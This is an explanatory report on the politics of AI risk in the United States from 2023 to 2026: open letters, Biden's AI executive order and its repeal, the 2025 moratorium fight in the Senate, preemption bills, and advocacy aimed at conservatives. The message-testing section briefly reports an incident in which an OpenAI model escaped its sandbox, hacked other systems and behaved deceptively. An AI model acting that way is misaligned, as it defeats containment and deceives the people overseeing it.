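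It is also unclear whether the letters changed anyone's mind. Both polls were taken after the pause letter, so they can't show whether it changed opinion. The extinction statement came out between the two polls, but worry hardly changed. A randomly chosen person in June had a 52 percent chance of being more worried than a randomly chosen person in April, where 50 percent would mean no difference. Pew's measure of concern jumped between 2022 and the summer of 2023, but ChatGPT alone could explain that.

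### Whether the companies meant it

The pause letter's signatories had insisted that decisions about powerful AI "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". Two months later, three such leaders were among the best-known signatories of the extinction statement, and critics questioned their motives. Wong (2023) interviewed several of these critics for *The Atlantic* in *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*.

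Some thought the warning was a form of advertising. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, said that talk of extinction "makes the product seem more powerful". Others thought the companies wanted favorable rules. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, argued that the companies would shape and weaken the new AI agency they were proposing. Political scientists call this regulatory capture, which Wei, Ezell and colleagues define in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* as industry using regulation for private benefit at the public's expense. Later in 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng accused large technology companies of "lying" about some risks to shut down competition, VentureBeat reported.

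The companies' behavior gave the critics some support. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the Senate in May that government intervention would be critical. Days later, he said that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if the European Union's AI rules were too strict, then denied any plan to leave.

Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat, according to Business Insider. Bengio was a university professor and was not selling a chatbot. Even Altman had written about the danger before OpenAI existed, so he did not invent it to promote ChatGPT. LeCun answered that Hinton and Bengio were "inadvertently helping" companies that wanted to ban openly available AI models. LeCun had an interest too, since Meta was releasing its models openly.

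The charge about motives therefore applies to only some of the signatories, and it does not settle whether the danger is real. The companies' responses to proposed regulation look more like a preference for light rules than a plan to crush competitors with heavy ones. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed a binding safety bill in California in 2024, and two years later OpenAI and Anthropic favored a voluntary federal testing program.

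### Biden's order and its repeal

The parties in Congress were still cooperating on AI in the summer of 2023. In July, Russell (2023) testified to a Senate subcommittee and praised its bipartisan approach. Mike Rounds, a Republican senator, was drafting AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader.

President Biden acted first, signing *Executive Order 14110* on October 30, 2023. It required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives presidents broad powers over private companies. Biden also meant the order to address fraud, discrimination, disinformation, job loss and threats to national security, so AI risk was only one of its subjects.

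People worried about AI risk had helped to write Biden's executive order. RAND, a think tank, played a critical role in drafting it, according to DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023), which summarizes an investigation by Politico. RAND received money from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that funded much of the work on AI risk and was financed mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

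Within about two months, Donald Trump promised at a campaign rally to repeal the order. By January 2024, technology lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were attacking Biden's use of emergency powers (Politico, *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order*, 2024). Rounds, one of the critics, said "There's not a national emergency" on AI.

The Republican National Committee approved a new platform on July 8, 2024, and the party's convention adopted it a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. Republicans pledged to repeal Biden's "dangerous" AI order, which they said held back innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas", and to support AI development "rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing" instead. In their own platform, Democrats called for rules to catch up with the technology, GZERO Media reported. At least one advocacy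 group, the Center for AI Policy, tried to work with the Republican wording. In *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024), it looked for the phrase's meaning in Vatican teaching and Chicago economics.

Most Republican voters supported the order's main ideas. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* (2024) cites an Ipsos poll from the fall of 2023 in which more than 70 percent of each party's supporters backed many of its measures, such as standards and tests for AI safety. Republicans were less supportive of other parts, with 39 percent backing easier immigration for skilled workers. TIME reported that the AI Policy Institute, the advocacy group, found in June 2024 that 75 percent of both Republicans and Democrats preferred a careful approach over a race to develop powerful AI. The first party divide over AI policy was therefore between leaders,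 and most voters had probably never heard of the order.

Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office.

### Why Republicans opposed the order

One explanation for the party divide is the decision to work through a single administration. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said in a statement quoted by Defense One that Biden's order "quickly politicized this issue" and derailed growing bipartisan momentum for legislation. Some AI safety advocates have since drawn a similar lesson from their own side's reliance on the Biden White House.

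The timing fits, since Rounds went from drafting legislation with Schumer to criticizing the order within months. But he objected to using the Defense Production Act to regulate AI, which does not show that he had given up on legislation. No one can know whether Congress would have acted if Biden had waited. More than 80 AI bills were before Congress in July 2024, and according to TIME, none was likely to pass soon.

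RAND's involvement did become a target. In a September 2024 letter, Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, demanded that RAND explain its part in the order (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Cruz pointed to a $16 million grant from Open Philanthropy and to RAND's ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, and argued that the order would protect established AI companies. Critics such as Whittaker had made much the same charge against the companies in 2023. Most of the letter, though, was about censorship, and Cruz dismissed the government's planned safety standards as "woke". He wrote it two months after the platform came out, so his complaint about RAND probably added to a quarrel already underway.

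Addressing AI risk in the same executive order as discrimination and disinformation may have done more damage. Republicans were already fighting the Biden administration over its dealings with social media companies, and when Trump promised to repeal the order, he also promised to ban the use of AI for censorship. The order did little about social media beyond encouraging labels and standards for AI-generated content.

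Trump may also have repealed the order simply because it was Biden's. His repeal came in "Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions", which listed Biden's AI order as item 2(ggg), according to the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). If the items run in alphabetical order, it was the fifty-ninth on the list. Such a long list suggests that Trump was clearing out Biden's policies generally, although he had singled out the AI order during the campaign.

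Industry lobbying may also explain the platform's promise of repeal. NetChoice, a trade group whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, welcomed the promise. In December 2023, the investor Ben Horowitz announced that his firm would support candidates who shared its views on technology and oppose those who did not. Trump said in June 2024 that the "tech guys" in California had given his campaign $12 million. According to Public Citizen's *Generative Influence*, the number of federal lobbyists working at least partly on AI rose from 1,332 in 2022 to 3,101 in 2024. That count includes lobbyists on every side, and none of these facts proves that lobbying led to the promise.

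California's SB 1047 shows that the industry would fight AI safety rules even without a contest between the parties. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, wrote to make developers of the most expensive models guard against catastrophic harm. A legislature with a large Democratic majority passed it in 2024. Nancy Pelosi, the former Democratic speaker of the House, opposed it, and Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor, vetoed it that September. Newsom objected that the bill covered only the largest models, regardless of how they were used, so company pressure may not have been decisive. The campaign for federal preemption later targeted state bills of this kind.

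Many Republicans also dislike regulation in general. Republicans and Democrats differed over a federal AI agency in Rethink Priorities' April 2023 poll, which suggests that this dislike would have caused some opposition whatever Biden did.

Events in 2026 help separate these explanations, because the proposal to test AI models then came from a Republican White House. In May, Trump was about to sign an order inviting companies to submit their most advanced models to security agencies up to 90 days before release. He postponed it after calls from Musk, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks, according to Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*. Lobbying could evidently stall such a plan even when it did not come from Biden.

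Trump signed a version on June 2 with a voluntary review window of 30 days. Some of its tasks resemble those in the order he had revoked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), though the new order is mainly about cybersecurity. His administration also made Anthropic suspend access to a model with advanced hacking abilities, which a general dislike of regulation does not easily explain.

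Biden's order gave Republicans a policy to campaign against, but it did not turn them permanently against government testing of AI. The clearest remaining difference between Biden's and Trump's orders is that Biden's required companies to share their test results, while Trump's relied on them to do so voluntarily. Lobbying and dislike of regulation probably contributed more to that difference than the advocates' choice of partner did.

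## The 2025 fight in Congress over banning state AI laws

Without a federal AI law, states wrote their own. By June 2025, state legislators had filed more than 1,000 AI bills that year, and 28 states and the Virgin Islands had adopted at least 75 measures, according to the fact-checking site PolitiFact (Tuquero, 2025). Most of the enacted laws dealt with everyday matters such as health care, employment, elections and the government's own use of AI. That spring, House Republicans tried to impose a ten-year ban on states enforcing nearly all such laws.

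### A ban inside a budget bill

The House put the ban in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's main tax and spending bill. Section 43201, reprinted in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025), opens with $500 million for modernizing federal computer systems. The moratorium follows and would bar state and local governments, for ten years, from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems.

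The definitions were broad. An automated decision system meant any process based on AI, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to influence or replace a human decision. States could still enforce any provision that carried a criminal penalty, as well as laws meant to make AI easier to adopt, as long as those laws placed no special demands on AI. A state could therefore have prosecuted someone for making illegal images with AI, but not have imposed a civil fine on a company for failing to publish a safety plan.

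The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* (Sullivan, 2025). The vote is poor evidence of support for the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican who voted yes, wrote twelve days later that she would have voted no "if I had known this was in there".

Republicans used a budget bill because the Senate can pass one with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes. Such bills must follow the Byrd rule, which excludes provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental. A plain ban was unlikely to qualify, as the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, pointed out. The version from Ted Cruz, by then chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, instead offered states $500 million for AI infrastructure if they paused their AI rules. The money would come through BEAD,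 a $42 billion program that extends broadband to places without it.

Cruz described the new program as "optional" in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Releases Updated Budget Reconciliation Text*, but opponents feared that states could lose far more. According to a critical analysis on the committee's website, one draft would withhold all $42.45 billion until every state certified its compliance, including states that wanted none of the new money. Utah, which already had AI laws, had been counting on $317 million. In the final wording, only states seeking a share of the $500 million had to freeze their rules, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline* (2025).

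### The case for one national rule

Supporters of the ban argued that a company selling the same AI model nationwide must either follow the strictest state's rules everywhere or build different versions for different states. Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican, told Fortune (2025) that "AI doesn't understand state borders" and that the Constitution leaves interstate commerce to the federal government. Sam Altman of OpenAI said it was hard to work out how to comply with "50 different sets of regulations".

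They also said the cost would fall hardest on small firms, which cannot afford large legal departments. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Conservatives, Little Tech, and Business Leaders Voice Support* quotes a start-up association that called the patchwork of state rules "a complete barrier to entry". Cruz warned that the patchwork would cause the United States to lose the AI race to China.

The ban's length also had defenders. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, argued in *Critics Were Wrong About the AI Moratorium* (2025) that ten years would give Congress time to study the technology and focus on real harms instead of hypothetical ones. It also expected a moratorium to force companies and their critics to negotiate a federal law.

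Avoiding conflicting state rules is a good reason to pass a national law, but the bill did not contain one, so companies would have faced neither state nor national AI rules. The ban might also have made a federal law less likely, because an industry free of state rules has little reason to ask Congress for national ones. Most of the 1,000 bills had not passed, so the patchwork of state laws was also smaller than it seemed.

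### How the Senate reached 99 to 1

Republicans held 53 of the 100 Senate seats, so if every Democrat voted to remove the ban, four Republicans could defeat it. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was its loudest Republican critic. At the end of June, she agreed with Cruz to shorten it to five years and exempt certain state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*.

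Advocacy groups quickly attacked the compromise, saying Tennessee would lose its protections for children and artists through a loophole, according to press coverage collected in *In the Media*. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, called the deal "Section 230 on steroids", according to IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through*. Section 230 shields online platforms from many lawsuits over what their users post. Blackburn withdrew from the deal, saying in a statement that the provision could let technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", as quoted by Hendrix (2025) in *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote*.

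That night a reporter counted three likely Republican votes against the ban, one too few to defeat it. After more followed, Cruz gave up and urged his colleagues to remove the provision. Early on July 1 the Senate struck it by 99 to 1. Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, cast the only vote to keep it. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB*, Tillis was voting against every amendment on principle.

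The margin therefore overstates the opposition. Many of the 99 senators didn't object strongly enough to say so until the ban was lost, and a few hours earlier a single senator might have decided the outcome.

### What the opponents said

Some of the most effective opposition came from Trump's own supporters. The conservative activist Mike Davis went on Steve Bannon's podcast and urged listeners to call their senators about an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*, an Associated Press story published by Cheddar. Many conservatives already believed these companies had censored them.

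In the Senate Commerce Committee's *10 More Organizations, 10 More Reasons to Oppose 10-Year AI Moratorium*, Democratic staff gathered ten statements from other opponents. The table lists the main reason each gave for opposing the moratorium.

| Opponent | Main ground |
|---|---|
| 17 Republican governors | States' right to regulate; basic safety and fairness |
| 40 state attorneys general | Known harms; hundreds of existing and pending state laws |
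| 260 state lawmakers | Laws protecting consumers, patients and artists |
| Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank | States' powers; abuses by large technology companies |
| Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights | Denial of health care, fake intimate images, scams |
| American Economic Liberties Project, an antimonopoly group | Holding large technology companies accountable |
| American Association for Justice, a trial lawyers' group | Injured people's ability to sue |
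| 140 civil society organizations | Accountability and public trust |
| Brennan Center, a legal institute | A decade without state rules |
| Center for Democracy & Technology | Risks to people with disabilities |

None of the ten statements mentions extinction, loss of human control or any other catastrophe from advanced AI. The governors came closest when they predicted that AI would "rebuild how we as a people function". But the examples in their full letter, Republican Governors (2025), are an Arkansas law against sexually explicit AI images of real people and a Utah law requiring companies to disclose when someone is talking to an AI. They also endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance". Democrats chose which statements to include, so the list is not a fair sample of what opponents said.

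Mowshowitz, who worries about extinction and was glad the ban failed, reached the same conclusion. Fears of catastrophe "were not expressed aloud almost at all", he wrote, apart from some remarks by the podcaster Joe Rogan. He presumed these fears had mattered a great deal in the background.

Advocates for AI safety evidently helped organize the opposition but let others make the public argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favors AI safety rules, publicized the state lawmakers' letter on the day they sent it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* counts "traditional AI safety advocates" as part of the coalition, alongside child-safety groups, Bannon and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. The campaign produced many letters and calls to senators but drew little attention to AI risk.

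They still gained from the moratorium's defeat, because the moratorium would probably have made a California law unenforceable. Since the start of 2026, that law has required major developers to explain how they plan to reduce catastrophic risks from their most advanced models (*Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws*, Insurance Journal, 2025).

### Voters in both parties favored regulation

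Political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst polled Americans about AI in April 2025, shortly before the ban appeared. They reported the results in July in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue* (Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, 2025). They described the sample as nationally representative but did not give its size. Their next poll, also in July, covered 1,000 people.

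| View | Republicans | Democrats | Partisan gap | All adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The government should strictly regulate AI | 54% | 66% | 12 points | 58% |
| AI will threaten the future of humanity | 53% | 60% | 7 points | 56% |
| AI will make me more productive | 29% | 29% | none | 29% |

In the poll, a majority of each party supported strict regulation. The pollsters went further and concluded that the parties were "of one mind" on regulation, because party made no significant difference once they accounted for age, race, education, ideology and other traits. That conclusion is too strong, because liberals are mostly Democrats and conservatives mostly Republicans, so adjusting for ideology removes much of the difference between the parties.

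Some of the 56 percent who thought AI would threaten humanity's future may have been thinking of mass unemployment or widespread false information rather than extinction.

Neither UMass question mentioned state laws. A May poll of 1,022 voters asked about the moratorium on them, and 59 percent were opposed. The poll was conducted by the firm Echelon Insights and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that was campaigning against the moratorium. These majorities made the ban risky to defend, but a senator who ignored them would have lost few votes, because few people rank AI as their top issue.

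### Why a ban drew allies that a warning had not

In 2023, experts published letters warning about a future danger, and nobody lost anything by ignoring them. The moratorium would have caused specific groups to lose something as soon as it took effect. Attorneys general would have lost laws they enforced, trial lawyers would have lost cases, and musicians would have lost protection against imitation of their voices. Many of these opponents already had staff, lawyers and access to senators.

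Each change to the ban's text drew the people it affected into the debate. Cruz tied the ban to broadband funding, which made it a problem for rural states with no particular interest in AI. His negotiations with Blackburn turned the argument to children and artists in Tennessee.

Opponents also needed to agree only on removing the provision. The Heritage Foundation and the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights would have struggled to write an AI law together. Supporters of a pause in 2023 had to persuade people that the danger was real, that a pause would reduce it and that other countries would not race ahead. Opponents of the ban did not need to make those arguments and could defend laws that states had already passed. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism* treats the question of who should write the rules as central to the debate.

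Timing may explain some of the difference. By 2025 the public had seen two more years of AI scams, fake nude images and chatbots implicated in suicides, so advocates giving a general warning might also have found more allies than they did in 2023.

### After Trump took a side

Trump "never said anything specific" about the ban, according to Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025). Davis said he had texted Trump to advise neutrality, against pressure from Cruz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and the White House AI adviser David Sacks. Republicans had no instruction from their president in the summer of 2025, so the 99 to 1 vote could not show whether the parties would still agree if a party leader took a strong position.

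The coalition was tested that November, when Republican leaders tried to revive the ban and Trump publicly backed them. It largely held, at least among state officials. Thirty-six attorneys general from both parties signed a letter against the ban, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025), compared with 40 in May. Congress again declined to pass the ban in December, but this is weaker evidence about Republicans than the summer vote, because the leaders had hoped to attach the ban to the annual defense bill, which needs Democratic votes in the Senate.

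Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It also cut off some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A president cannot repeal a state law, so the order relied on lawsuits and the threat of lost funds.

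In April 2026 the Justice Department joined a suit by Elon Musk's company xAI over Colorado's law against discrimination by AI systems, the only state law Trump had named in his order, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Before any court ruled, Colorado replaced the law with a weaker one based on notifying people. The suit may have gotten the administration what it could not get from Congress, though businesses had been pressing Colorado to change the law anyway. In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a statement that federal rules override conflicting state laws like Colorado's. EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the commission has no such power.

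In June 2026, Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, in proposing to block some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Unlike the 2025 ban, their draft included federal safety rules. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed for the most advanced AI, but "net-negative as written" because it would override so many state laws. Bullock also noted that the White House had begun to take AI's security risks seriously after Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual hacking abilities, that April.

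Trump's intervention did not split officials over preemption along party lines. Voters may have become more divided by party. The partisan gap on regulation was wider in Annenberg's early 2026 poll than in the UMass poll, but the two questions are too different to establish a trend.

In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, with three sponsors from each party. Federal officials could restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and violators would face fines of up to $10 million a day, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. In return, the bill would bar states from placing new duties on developers concerning catastrophic risk, such as outside audits or incident reports. States could still protect minors, regulate businesses that use AI and enforce general consumer law.

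That exchange could split the coalition of 2025. Child-safety groups, consumer advocates and most state officials would keep the laws they had fought for. Only the state laws on catastrophic risk would be at stake, and hardly anyone had defended those in public. Advocates worried about AI risk would have to decide whether the federal rules were worth losing those laws. If they opposed the bill, they might have to do so with few of their former allies.

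Congress had not passed a preemption law by late November 2026, and Democrats were due to take control of the House in January. Trahan had by then proposed "floor preemption", which would replace weaker state laws with federal rules but leave more protective state laws in force.

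## Appeals to conservatives and the dispute over staying nonpartisan

From January 2025, Republicans held the White House and both houses of Congress. Most people who worked on AI risk leaned left, and Biden had been the last president to take up their ideas. They now needed conservative support for any federal action, and several advocates tried to win it in the second half of 2025. People worried about AI risk still disagree about whether advocates should involve the parties at all.

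### Separate advertisements for the right and the left

Brendan Steinhauser, who founded the Washington nonprofit Alliance for Secure AI, was an early organizer of the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and had run campaigns for Republican members of Congress. The Alliance began with television advertising, and on June 30, 2025, it launched a six-figure campaign in the Washington area with two different advertisements, according to The Hill's *New AI safety group launches ad buy to build right-left alliance* (2025).

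The advertisement for conservatives ran on Fox News and Newsmax. In it, Senator Ted Cruz asks Elon Musk for the odds of "killer robots annihilating humanity", and Musk puts them at about 20 percent. Steve Bannon then warns that AI will eliminate technology workers' jobs. The advertisement for liberals ran on MSNBC and CNN. In it, the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein predicts that AI will disrupt labor markets more than anything before it, and Senator Bernie Sanders says that today's jobs will be gone in 10 or 15 years.

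In each advertisement, viewers heard about lost jobs from people their own side already knew, and conservatives also heard about extinction. Cruz was an odd choice because he was trying that same day to save his ban on state AI laws, but the clip showed conservative viewers a leading Republican treating the danger as worth asking about.

The Senate rejected the ban 99 to 1 the next morning. Marsha Blackburn's withdrawal from her deal with Cruz explains the result better than the advertisements, which had aired for less than a day. No one is known to have measured how the advertisements affected viewers' opinions.

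### A talk to national conservatives

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico, took the argument to conservatives in person that September at the National Conservatism Conference in Washington. The conference had about 1,200 registered attendees, including Trump administration staff, and its speakers included three Republican senators. Miller introduced himself as a conservative, a patriot and a parent. He was already well known among people who worry about AI risk.

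Miller opened his talk with extinction, but said many people seemed "weirdly unconcerned" about it because they found it too speculative or distant. He spent most of the talk on what superintelligence, even if everyone survived it, would do to things conservatives value.

Miller said AI tutors would teach children the secular, left-wing values of the San Francisco Bay Area. He compared AI systems to immigrants who would take Americans' jobs without sharing their traditions, and asked why people who wanted stronger borders on land were not defending digital ones. He predicted that when nobody could earn a wage, families would live on welfare for as long as AI companies were willing to pay for it. He also said artificial companions would be so appealing that young people would stop marrying, and that people who expected superintelligence to meet all their needs were creating a false god.

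Miller wanted a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development, enforced through regulations and treaties. He also wanted the public to shun developers as "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". To those who feared losing a race with China, he replied that both countries were racing toward the same cliff, so each would want to stop once it recognized the danger. This argument works only if both governments come to believe in the danger, since one that doubted it would still have a reason to continue.

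Miller said his talk went well, drawing good questions and requests from conservative media, including an interview for Bannon's program *War Room*. But the audience needed little persuading to distrust the industry. Almost every speaker who discussed AI was suspicious of technology companies, and Bannon won applause for saying that Silicon Valley should not make decisions for Americans. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, told the same conference that AI threatened the "common man" (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *ICYMI*, 2025). Miller added the fear of extinction, but nobody surveyed the audience to find out whether they came to share it.

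### A statement signed by Bannon and Rice

The Future of Life Institute, which had organized the 2023 pause letter, tried to get the left and the right to sign the same text. On October 22, 2025, it published a statement calling for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that superintelligence would be safe and controllable, and until there was "strong public buy-in".

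Bannon, the broadcaster Glenn Beck and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, all signed the letter. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), a later-dated copy of the institute's press release, also lists a retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, two evangelical leaders, an adviser to the pope, and Prince Harry. The number of signatures passed 50,000, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety.

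In 2023 the organizers had relied on scientists' credentials. This time they added people whom particular audiences trusted for other reasons, and who made the case in their own terms. Johnnie Moore, one of the evangelicals, called superintelligent machines "immoral" as well as dangerous. Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, spoke of human rights and justice. The condition about public consent suited populists who resent decisions by distant elites.

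The text was worded so that many people could sign it, but this also meant they could interpret it differently. The computer scientist Stuart Russell said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures, which is much milder than the word "prohibition" suggests.

The Future of Life Institute saw the pairing of Bannon and Rice as a sign that AI was one of the few issues on which left and right agreed. But neither held office, so neither could commit a party to anything. Axios' *AI leaders push to pause superintelligence* (2025) noted that the institute's 2023 letter had had little effect. No government has since adopted the prohibition.

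The institute released a poll alongside the statement. The firm Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults online between September 29 and October 5. The firm's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) sorts respondents by their view of "superhuman AI", which it defines much as others define superintelligence.

| View of superhuman AI | Share of adults | Political profile |
|---|---|---|
| Never develop it, or only once it is proven safe and controllable | 64% | Ideologically similar to all adults |
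| Ambiguous | 16% | 44% Democratic, more than among all adults |
| Develop it through normal business processes or as quickly as possible | 16% | 47% Republican, more than among all adults |

Opposition therefore came from across the political spectrum, but the few enthusiasts were more often Republican. In a separate question, 64 percent supported an immediate pause on advanced AI, and 73 percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025).

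Max Tegmark, the institute's president, went further and said "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure covers everyone except the 5 percent who chose "as quickly as possible", so it includes about 11 percent who would let companies build superhuman AI in the normal course of business and the 16 percent with ambiguous views.

Respondents had also just read a description of superhuman AI that most voters have never seen. It said that many researchers think AI could go from expert level to superhuman within months or even weeks, and that critics warn of "extreme risks", though it also mentioned "enormous benefits". Some answers were probably not firm. Among people who knew least about what AI can do, heavy regulation was the most popular approach, yet 39 percent also supported unrestricted development. Because the interviews ended 17 days before the statement appeared,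 the poll cannot show whether Bannon's signature, or anyone else's, changed opinions.

### What persuaded conservatives in message tests

Better evidence on persuasion came in summer 2026, when the research firm Engagious held focus groups with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women. It used dial tests, in which people turn a dial as they listen to show how they feel about each part of a message. The firm's *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds.

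In the first round, in late July, participants heard that they should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. The Alliance had relied on Musk's warning in its advertisement aimed at conservatives, and Miller had told his audience that the head of every major AI company had warned of extinction. Both may have cited authorities whom conservatives don't find persuasive.

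For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the executives with an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its "sandbox", a closed environment for running software safely, then hacked others and behaved deceptively. The incident became known by the name of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Most participants had not heard of it, and many were horrified. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on people who had earlier dismissed such dangers as fearmongering.

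Engagious gives no figures for that effect, and focus groups are small. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, acknowledging that the danger sounded like science fiction and replacing the claim that AI makes people "dumber" with the claim that AI is "dehumanizing". Either change could have helped. The groups also may not have heard a good case for the other side, since Engagious considered many arguments in its pro-technology script weak.

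Still, the results raise doubts about tailoring arguments to each party, because a single script worked with both sides. It began with present harms, such as lost jobs and harm to children, then moved to the escaped model, future catastrophe, and finally specific rules. The groups differed mostly over those rules. Conservatives distrusted "more regulation" as an idea but accepted particular measures, such as government testing and a "kill switch". Some liberals doubted that the government could enforce them. Conservatives worried more about China, but most of the conservative men who feared that China would ignore any limits still supported a binding international agreement.

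In the first round, participants supported all six proposed policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. An advocate who only wants the policies could therefore skip the argument about extinction. But people who support testing because they worry about harm to children may not object if a law leaves out catastrophic risk.

Some critics object to message testing altogether. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a newsletter essay, accepts that people can honestly fear extinction but condemns organizations that survey the public to find "whatever messages will turn people against AI". All kinds of political campaigns test messages, and an argument that tests well may also be true. But the complaint does fit Engagious's switch from "dumber" to "dehumanizing", which it made after participants found the first argument unconvincing.

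### Keeping AI risk out of party politics

Many advocates think that the movement should have as little to do with parties as possible. *AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* describes a hypothetical astronomer who has found an asteroid with a 50 percent chance of hitting Earth, but who posts constantly about zoning reform between television interviews. Even if she is right about zoning, people will wonder how real the asteroid can be if she has time for zoning reform.

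The essay asks advocates to avoid every political cause they do not need, while accepting that they will engage in politics because they want governments to regulate companies and sign treaties. Organizations would take no position on other issues, people with public roles would keep their other opinions private, and the movement would recruit champions in both parties.

*Your hot takes are killing your credibility*, by a staff member of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, gives similar advice to individual experts. An expert who takes a side on an unrelated dispute loses listeners on the other side, and opponents can use the remark against anyone else who warns about AI. The expert gains little, because people do not look to AI researchers for opinions on other subjects. The essay adds that advocates should make only arguments that others can repeat, and a Democrat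 could hardly repeat most of Miller's talk.

The best reason to stay nonpartisan is that AI rules have to outlast elections, and Biden's executive order on AI did not. Most bills also need votes from both parties to pass the Senate.

But advocates do not control whether an issue becomes partisan. Climate advocates had a universal message, and the issue still divided the parties. The Daily Wire's *See the Woke AI Father's Day Scenario* describes an advertisement in which a chatbot asks a woman whether she also wants to honor her "gestating parent". A narrator then says that "Liberal lawmakers want to regulate AI in their states" and tells viewers to support Trump's national AI legislation. Scientists could not have prevented this by showing restraint. NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI* reports that views in Congress already "largely track party lines",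 with most Democrats wanting more guardrails and most Republicans wanting a hands-off approach.

One reader of the ControlAI essay objected that audiences are good at guessing an expert's politics, and that supposedly neutral experts have lost much of their influence anyway. Another noted that Pete Hegseth, Trump's defense secretary, had just attacked effective altruism, the charitable movement that supplied much of AI safety's money and staff, during a dispute with Anthropic. The essay's author replied that this was what happened when experts strayed into partisan politics. The attack can support either view, because nobody knows what Hegseth would have said about a movement that had been more careful to avoid partisan politics.

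Staying silent about parties may also damage the movement's own judgment. Some effective altruists argue that newcomers conclude parties do not matter when respected figures never discuss them in public. Researchers then avoid the subject, funders do not pay for it, and organizations that do study it keep their findings to themselves. As a result, members understand the US government, perhaps the most important actor on AI, poorly and expect it to behave much as it did under Biden. The Trump administration's deep cuts to foreign aid in 2025 surprised many of them.

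These critics think most of the community should stay nonpartisan while some members analyze politics openly and others work within each party. This arrangement would address much of their complaint without contradicting the advice to stay out of unrelated causes, because an organization can study the parties closely without its scientists posting about immigration.

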